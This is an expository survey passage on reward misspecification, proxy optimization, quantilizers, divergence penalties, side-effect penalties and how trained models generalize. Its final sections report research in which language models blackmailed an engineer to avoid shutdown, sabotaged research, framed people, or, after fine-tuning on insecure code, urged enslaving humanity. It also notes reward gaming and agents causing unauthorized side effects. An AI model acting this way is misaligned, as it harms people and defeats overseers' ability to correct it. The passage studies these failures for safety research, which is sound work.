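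The result changes if new abilities let the AI push beauty below its old minimum. Keep the limit at 20 and suppose the AI can now create ugliness, which counts as negative beauty, whenever that frees up resources:

| Lowest possible y | Happiness x | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.2 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.3 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |

The AI gains only 0.07 units of happiness, while people lose almost 10 units of value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this danger. An AI that manages farmland could gain more options by acquiring land or by finding a way to drain the rivers. In this model, the same flawed objective can leave people better off if the AI gains land and ruin them if it becomes able to drain the rivers.

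Extra resources wouldn't help people whose true reward was x × y, because giving up either x or y would reduce that reward to zero, just as giving up c or h would for the family that valued c × h.

### What passing a test can rule out

Leaving a feature out is a large mistake that designers might hope to avoid. Cross and colleagues ask what could still go wrong after an AI has passed a demanding test of its values. They call a set of values *catastrophic* if optimizing it harder and harder eventually brings the true reward down to its lowest possible level, whatever optimization method the AI uses and whatever probabilities the states start with. Values that lead to disaster under only some methods therefore don't count.

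In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, each scored from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which the AI's score may differ from the true reward. If people don't consider any state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass any test that allows an error on even one state. For example, an AI could give the worst state a score of 1 and score every other state correctly, and it would then prefer the worst state to all others.

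The railway AI has this fault. It is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows a 25% error rate. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and an AI that was wrong only about the worst one would pass a test that allowed one error per million settings.

If people do consider some states perfect, the AI has to misjudge all of those as well, or it might settle on one of them. When people give at least three different scores across the states, the share of errors the test must tolerate is

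(number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic set of values must be wrong about at least 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. People who would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes can therefore use a less demanding test. But a test that excludes every catastrophic set of values may still allow dangerous ones. An AI that correctly gave the perfect states a score of 1, but gave the worst state a 1 as well, would be indifferent between the worst state and the perfect ones and might bring about any of them.

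Another version describes the world by continuous quantities, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Scores must change without sudden jumps and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A set of values passes the test if errors larger than some tolerance are rarer than some chosen probability. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic set of values can always pass, however small the tolerance and the probability are.

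The proof starts with the true reward and flattens its highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance. It then adds a narrow spike at the worst state, rising to a score of 1, and a narrow dip to 0 at some other state, so the scores still cover the full range. If the spike and the dip are thin enough, random tests will almost never land on them. An AI that searches hard enough will concentrate on the top of the spike, where the true reward is 0.

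A spike that thin must be extremely steep. If training could produce only values that change gradually, a large error about one state would come with large errors about its neighbours, so random tests would be more likely to find one. But gradual change helps much less in a complicated world. Suppose the large errors extend a distance of 0.1 from the worst state. They can cover 20% of a world that is a line of length 1, but less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of a world with 100 independent quantities that each range from 0 to 1.

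A bound on the largest error anywhere would rule out such spikes and limit the regret to twice the bound, however hard the AI searched. But nobody can establish such a bound by sampling. If a million random tests found no large errors, people could be about 95% confident that fewer than three states in a million had one. In a junction with 100 switches, that could still leave about 4 × 10²⁴ badly misjudged settings, and a single one is enough to mislead an AI that searches hard enough to find it.

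With two switches, people could check all four settings. Restricting what an AI can reach therefore reduces the number of states the AI has to be right about and makes it easier for people to check that it is right.

Even a guaranteed bound on the error is useful only if the bound is small compared with what a good policy earns. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. After reaching the goal, it has to wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there forever.

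A household robot might get a reward of 100 for cleaning the house, which it can do once every 1,000 minutes, for an average of 0.1 a minute. If its learned reward also mistakenly gives it 5 a minute for sitting on its dock with a full battery, it will never leave the dock. The error is 5% of the reward for a clean house but 50 times what cleaning earns per minute.

### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

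Cross and colleagues also study an AI that values every attribute people value but may trade them off differently. Its favourite state always lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. They prove that some such AI will bring the true reward to or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has a true reward that low. The result assumes that the attributes are bounded.

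Their example is an AI that manages a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. A strong enough preference for volume would lead it to spend the whole budget on huge numbers of meals that nobody enjoys. The owner would then get only one of the two goals, despite having taught the AI both.

In Neth's example, the theorem means that an AI that values both happiness and beauty can do as badly as one that ignores beauty, since the worst states on the frontier total 4.25. But its weights have to be very wrong to cause that much harm. An AI that weights happiness three times as heavily as beauty would choose about 3.9 units of happiness and 2.3 of beauty, for a total of 6.2, only 0.4 below the best. An AI gives up beauty completely only when it weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty.

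Bringing the true reward down to its lowest possible level is harder still. It requires a reachable state that no other state matches or exceeds on every attribute, and that does not itself match or exceed any other state on every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. If an AI cares about everything people care about, that therefore gives some protection against total loss, though not against results that people would regard as very poor.

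### Possible failures and likely ones

All these theorems show that bad values could pass a test, not that training would produce such values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't consider the function with a spike at the worst state particularly natural, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strong test to serve people well.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. Researchers would therefore have to study real training methods to find an answer.

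*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* bounds how far a proxy could overrate the policies an optimizer can reach. This bound has the same limitation. It is also informative only if someone can estimate how errors grow with distance from the starting policy, which the paper leaves to experiments.

The theorems confirm that a low average error doesn't make an AI safe to optimize without limit. But they don't establish Yudkowsky's premise that a trained AI will get an essential part of human values wrong. Rohin Shah could accept them all and still predict that machine learning will usually produce something close enough to what people value. Wentworth could reply that the theorems show why predicting this outcome doesn't verify it.

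### How much information people would have to supply

Another way to measure the required accuracy is to count how much people would have to tell an AI about their values. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, do this for harder search among a fixed set of answers. In their model, the true rewards of a language model's possible answers vary independently around an average, with a standard deviation of σ. Developers collect M comparisons between answers and let the trained policy depart from the original one by at most K, where K is the average measure of departure (the KL divergence) that developers commonly penalize. The improvement over the original policy is then at most

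σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't increase this limit unless people supply more comparisons. To keep up, the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with K. If p is 1, the requirements are roughly these:

| Permitted departure K | Comparisons needed, about | Greatest possible improvement |
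|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 3.2σ |
| 10 | 11,000 | 4.5σ |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 5.5σ |

Tripling the permitted departure requires about 22,000 times as much data and raises the greatest possible improvement by less than 75%. The formula closely fits the experiments with trained reward models. It sets an upper limit on how much people can gain, but it doesn't show that the outcome gets worse when the AI searches further.

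Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens when designers have to fix an objective before they know which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. A list with one acceptable outcome isn't enough, because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designers need a second choice, a third, and so on. If a capable AI can achieve any particular outcome with a probability of at most p, averaged over the environments it might face, the objective must carry at least

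D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here D measures how hard it is to do acceptably well by chance. Suppose acceptable performance means an average reward of 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary objective would earn about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in ten, the objective needs at least 40 bits, and if p is one in a million, it needs at least 4 million.

Designers could easily supply four million bits, which is half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

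That estimate depends heavily on an assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Neither people nor trained networks learn values that way. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that this won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a whole group may be as hard to reach as one of its members.

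That is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for broad ones. An AI that runs an electricity grid may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of events, but it can very probably produce some sequence in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If people value all those sequences about equally, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The theorem is most worrying if value varies unpredictably among the outcomes an AI might bring about. People who call value fragile believe something close to this.

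The theorem also applies only to an AI capable enough to find the best policy for its objective, and only if nobody updates the objective later. In the same model, random behaviour is safe, because causing a disaster takes skill. Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI with even a very small amount of information about what people want can do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as it stays close enough to that policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. An objective too crude for a very capable AI to maximize safely can still be useful to one that searches less hard.

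## Limiting optimization so that less accuracy is needed

To use Goldilocks' Law, developers need a way to limit how strongly a capable AI optimizes, and researchers have proposed several. Each relies on something people may trust more than the AI's values, such as a record of ordinary human behaviour or a person who can answer questions. An AI limited in any of these ways achieves less than one with perfect values could.

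### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them, then ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, but someone optimizing as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad ones.

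The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer spreads all its probability over actions that had a share q of the base probability, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy misses, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

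Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base level, however bad the proxy is. Suppose human cleaners flood the kitchen on one visit in 10,000. A robot that picks from the top tenth of their cleaning plans will flood it at most once in 1,000 visits, even if its proxy gives flooding the highest score. A robot that maximized the same proxy would flood the kitchen every time.

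A smaller q raises the average proxy score but weakens the guarantee. In the table, the plans' proxy scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a flood counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. The last column is the average score minus the largest possible expected loss.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Highest flood risk | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
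| 1 (copying the humans) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 10 | −96.6 |

Each row after the second adds less than one point to the score and multiplies the possible risk by ten. The best guarantee here is about 0.9, when q is roughly a fifth.

*Explained Simply* describes Taylor's optimality theorem as showing that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if people know nothing about the hidden harm except that the base policy's expected harm is limited. This is because all the harm might come from the action whose probability the AI increased by the largest factor relative to the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this result needs a limit on how much better an action can be than its proxy score. Human cleaners might do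 something very valuable that the proxy ignores, such as noticing a gas leak, and a quantilizer might stop doing it. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either copying the humans or maximizing the proxy has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying the humans has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot trained to maximize it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, which learned from the top 1% of demonstrations, also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

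The bound also covers only one choice at a time. Suppose a human cleaner leaves a window open one day in ten, and the robot's proxy ranks fresh air above everything else. Leaving it open for one day does no harm, but six days in a row lets in enough damp to ruin the carpet. If the human decides independently each day, the chance of leaving it open on all six days of a given run is one in a million. A robot that picks from its top tenth every morning will leave the window open every day and ruin the carpet. Six separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by as much as (1/q)⁶, which is a million when q is 0.1.

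The robot could instead pick from the top tenth of whole six-day plans, which would keep the risk to 10 in a million. But good and bad days average out in a long plan, so choosing among long plans gains less per day. If daily scores are independent, the top tenth of 100-day plans beats the human by only about 0.18 points a day, compared with 1.8 for choosing each day separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies an easier case, in which the hidden harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step, and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy.

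Developers also need a base distribution they can trust. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. A model that imitates people could supply the distribution, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the model imitates their rare mistakes as well as their ordinary behaviour.

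### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a looser limit, the penalty for departing from a reference model. They usually measure the departure by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Here π(a) is the trained model's probability of choosing a, and π₀(a) is the reference model's.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to compare the states and actions that the two policies visit, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome, as in the insulin simulation. The second is to replace the logarithm with the ratio itself, which gives the *chi-squared divergence*:

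χ² = Σ μ(s, a) · [μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1]

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the trained and reference policies spend on each state and action. This punishes rare departures much more heavily. The model that gave 1% of its answers to something its reference model almost never produced had a KL divergence of only about 0.13, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 10,000.

With these changes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Then

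gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the limit would be −0.25, and the true reward might have fallen. The theorem assumes that the AI never does anything the reference policy never does. For penalties on actions alone, they prove that almost no guarantee of this kind is possible.

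They also tested the penalties in simulations, where higher scores are better:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.2 | −73,400 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

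Both penalties prevented the collapse. The penalty on visited states and actions also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing visited states is the same as penalizing actions. In that setting, the chi-squared version scored 16.9 and the KL version scored 16.8.

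These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers report each penalty at the strength that earned the most true reward. Developers outside a simulation can't see the true reward, so they would have to estimate the correlation r and set the strength from that. The visited-state penalty is also harder to compute and requires a second network to estimate how far the policies differ.

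### When rare errors are enormous

The KL penalty has another weakness if the learned reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows.

Suppose a language model's ordinary answers score about 0, but it occasionally produces a worthless answer that the learned reward scores at t, with a probability of 1/t². Training can make one of these freak answers slightly more common:

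| Score of the freak answer | Frequency before training | Frequency after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

In every row, the average learned reward rises by 10 while the answers become no more useful. The KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors get more extreme, so even a severe penalty can't rule out this kind of false improvement. If the frequency of a freak answer fell exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in every row. The chi-squared divergence works better in this example because it stays at about 100 in every row, but it would also shrink if the frequency fell only as fast as 1/t^1.5.

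Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but in their theorem the model merely fails to achieve a higher true reward than the reference model. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of the answers, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

In tests of two openly available reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text found by a deliberate search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the errors in real reward models are probably related to quality, so the favorable theorem may not apply to them.

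Developers can prevent the problem by capping the learned reward, but a cap can cause other mistakes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading AI. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Stopping before the proxy goes wrong

Another approach lets the AI optimize its proxy freely, then stops it partway. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a side, then along that side.

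The process resembles a walk across a field by someone who wants to go north-east but follows a compass that points due east. Distance east is the proxy reward, and distance north-east is the true reward. After walking 10 metres east, they are about 7.1 metres further north-east. Then they meet a wall that runs south-south-east. Following it for another 10 metres takes them 3.8 metres further east but loses 3.8 metres of their progress north-east, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

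The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. In the field, with θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is about 0.71. The walker's proxy gain is 1 metre per metre walked before the wall and 0.38 after it, so they stop at the wall. If the angle is no larger than θ, the true reward never falls during training.

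But the compass reading is equally consistent with a walker who wants to go south-east, and that walker would have gained 9.2 metres by following the wall. The rule has to prevent losses for both walkers, so it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward early stopping loses in simulated environments, using 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and training settings. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, so most did not need the stopping rule to prevent a fall. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it where avoiding a decline is essential. If developers set θ too low, the rule may stop training too late to prevent a decline.

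### Penalizing side effects

Limits can also apply to an AI's effects on the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β · d

where d measures how far the world has departed from some baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. They want a robot that walks around a vase in its path but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. Suppose d is 0.5 for either breakage, walking around the vase costs the robot 1 and an omelette is worth 10. With β at 4, the penalty is 2, so the robot spares the vase and makes the omelette. With β at 1 it breaks the vase, and with β at 30 it refuses to cook.

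The choice of baseline matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If the robot compares the world with how it started, it has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one simulation, it took a dish off a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant before a hungry customer could eat it. If the robot instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward, then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and they project the two options forward to catch delayed effects.

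They measure d by the average loss in how easily the robot could reach each possible state. Suppose a room's state depends only on whether each of two vases is whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes half of the four states unreachable and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable, so the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75. A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

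The robot doesn't need to know that people value vases, but it needs an accurate model of what its actions make impossible. It also treats all lost possibilities alike, so losing the family's photographs counts the same as losing an old shopping list.

A related penalty, *attainable utility preservation*, measures changes in the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. It counts gains as well as losses, so it discourages the AI from acquiring power that its task doesn't require. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and collapse by simple rules. Preserving the ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects, and it reduced task performance only modestly. Turner and colleagues argue that the penalty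 gives designers time to correct a flawed objective, which would favor correction in Grace's race. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the penalty's strength during use, with guarantees on how often the AI breaks the limits.

AI agents still cause side effects that nobody authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and found such effects in 15.2% of runs. They also appeared in 12.8% of the successful runs, and checking only whether the agent finished its task would miss these cases. The side effects were most common when the request was ambiguous, which suggests that the agents should sometimes have asked what the user meant.

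### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI systems to ask for help whenever they meet something unlike their training. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. Its training data fits equally well with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't work out which is right by reasoning about that data. Until help arrives, it should wait or do something known to be safe.

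Even the robot that walked through the unlocked study could have asked for help if it had noticed that the door had never been open before. Noticing that a situation is new may be much easier than knowing what people value in it.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an AI can learn this way even when some mistakes are permanent. An AI that learns only by trial and error can't have such a guarantee, because if one of two unmarked doors leads to a good state forever and the other to a bad one, it can't tell which to choose. Their AI mostly follows a standard learning method but asks a mentor what to do when its situation is too unlike those it has already seen. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the AI would ask 100 questions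 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and that the AI can measure similarity perfectly. Experiments suggest that the second assumption is a strong one. Plaut's group returned to the game in which an agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. When they moved the coin, several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods was asking with a fixed probability at each step, which made the agent likely to get help if it played for a long time. Plaut points out that this worked only because running to the wrong place did no harm.

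Simple instructions worked better for language models. On 144 simulated tasks, the researchers told 12 models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't include a prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

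Training models to ask for clarification may be harder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the small models trained on the effects of their tools learned to ask when it was unclear which contact a user meant. Further training can also undo caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which training on a small number of adversarial examples circumvented a model's earlier safety training.

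Plaut accepts that an AI with hostile aims would avoid asking for guidance and misreport its uncertainty. He hopes to prevent such aims by training AIs to remain unsure of their true objective, so that they have a reason to ask. His proposal is for building a cooperative AI, and it offers little protection against one that is already scheming.

### Whether a limited AI can do the most useful work

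One objection to all these methods is that people want advanced AI precisely for tasks that need strong search and lead to new situations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an AI optimize less hard restricts its planning everywhere, including where its objective is fine, and that the loss of performance will probably be too large for the safety gained.

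The quantilizer's bound shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a human research team would find a cure for a disease in one attempt in a million and cause a terrible accident in one in 100 million. To find the cure reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and the risk of an accident could then be as high as one in 100. If accidents were as common as cures, the bound would allow an accident every time. Limiting the search helps only when the trusted distribution contains far more successes than disasters, and it can't help find a cure that the team would never have found.

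One reply is to limit only the kind of optimization that causes trouble. DeepMind's plan favors limiting how far ahead an AI plans. During training, the AI gets no credit for results beyond a short period, and a person or another system approves steps that look promising in the longer run. The AI then has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes but can still search hard for a good next step. In experiments the plan describes, this method prevented language models from gaming their reward over several steps. But the AI won't learn a long-term strategy whose early steps look pointless to whoever approves them.

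Taylor also proposed quantilizers that limit their impact only within a specified domain. Similarly, an AI that looks for mathematical proofs can search without restriction if a reliable program checks each proof and the AI can't affect anything else. Its objective is accurate in every state it can reach, so it can find entirely new proofs without understanding human values. Few tasks are this self-contained. An AI that designs a drug can search freely among molecules, but somebody has to decide whether to test the drug on patients.

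Another reply is that AI doesn't have to do the hardest tasks straight away. Carlsmith's plan relies on AIs of intermediate ability to help with safety research, and a moderate limit may not make them much less useful for that. If people checked the results and used them to improve the base distribution, the next AI could safely do things that would have been very unusual for the first. Without those checks, the ratios would multiply from one round to the next, as they did with the open window.

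Competition makes any of these limits hard to keep, because developers notice the performance they lose to a limit long before they notice the harm it prevents. If the makers of the cleaning robot reduced q from 0.1 to 0.01, they would see cleaner houses within days. The risk of a flood could rise from 1 in 1,000 visits to 1 in 100, but with one visit a day, nobody might find out for months.

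## How trained AI systems behave outside their training situations

The theorems about spikes and missing attributes show what flawed values could do, but they don't show which values training will produce. To learn that, researchers have to train AI systems and test them in new situations. In 2025, Anthropic placed language models from several developers in fictional dilemmas where each could pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which are very different from the work of an agent that reads a company's email and decides what to do about it.

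### Good behaviour that carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this failure to study which kinds of training carry over to unfamiliar situations. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two older models whose basic training predated Anthropic's account of the dilemmas, so neither could recognize them. They mainly measured the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time before further training. The table shows the rate after further training on example conversations and gives the length of those conversations in tokens (words or pieces of words).

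| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model declines the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the second row, every example showed the model turning down an offer much like those in the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. Adding reasons to the refusals lowered it far more. The advice in the last row resembled the test least and needed the least data. In those examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked it through with them. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the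 topic alone did little.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, but training on advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on similar dilemmas had made the test less informative, because the score improved while the wider problem remained.

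Kutasov and colleagues got further improvements by training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material dealt with blackmail, but a large set of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model continues the scene as its earlier training text would suggest, and much of that text is science fiction about dangerous machines. This may be why the stories help. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The model's good conduct seems to have depended partly on playing a particular character, which it could stop doing in an unfamiliar situation.

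These experiments are good evidence that training can improve conduct well outside the situations it covers, but weaker evidence about how far the improvement extends. The researchers tried many versions of their data and could see which ones lowered the misconduct rate, so the three scenarios were not a completely independent test of the most successful versions. The gains lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour. Long training on programming tasks might weaken the gains more. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes AI agents that try to repair such faults, leaves open whether the repairs would survive extensive training on other tasks.

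*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and from the same company, is more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies the internal workings of Claude models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, and it includes no rates to compare with those in the table. The two accounts are compatible if most alignment training performs like the second row of the table and developers have to search for the exceptions. In that case, Rohin Shah's prediction that machine learning would usually get close enough to human values looks too optimistic about what happens by default, though not about what developers can achieve.

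### Faults that spread

Faults learned in training can also appear in new situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended enslaving humanity and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

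When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the code didn't have this effect. The code was just as unsafe, so the difference probably lay in what writing it implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely to have other bad intentions than someone who helps a teacher.

Suppose a household robot earns its reward by sweeping dirt under the rug while the family is out. It could learn that dirt belongs under the rug, or learn to deceive the family whenever it can get away with it. Both lessons fit its training equally well. If it learns the second, it may also lie about who broke the window, although nobody rewarded it for that.

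This complicates the idea, drawn from the bound on regret, that errors matter only in states that the AI's policy or the best policy visits. Training a neural network adjusts connections that it uses in every situation, so a wrong reward on a few programming tasks can damage its behaviour in situations where every reward was right. These shared connections probably also explain why training on good advice improved conduct in dilemmas at work.

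The video game agent that ignored the coin had also learned something its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often. Shah and colleagues described a language model that had learned from examples to ask for missing numbers before doing a sum, but asked a pointless question even when no number was missing. A little variety in training can prevent such mistakes, but only if designers think of the right thing to vary.

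Later work complicates the results on insecure code. Researchers usually have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the resulting rates depend on the questions, the scoring model and these cut-offs, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than bad values. They measured eight kinds of misconduct separately in 8 openly available models after training on 13 sets of data. Models with similar overall rates often behaved quite differently. For example, one model might mostly deceive its users while another mostly gives reckless advice.

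*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubt about how deep the change goes. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the experimenters then found that this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, they could make the same models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. This reversibility is encouraging for anyone who relies on correction, but the experiments also show that something as trivial as the length of an answer can determine whether a repair appears to work.

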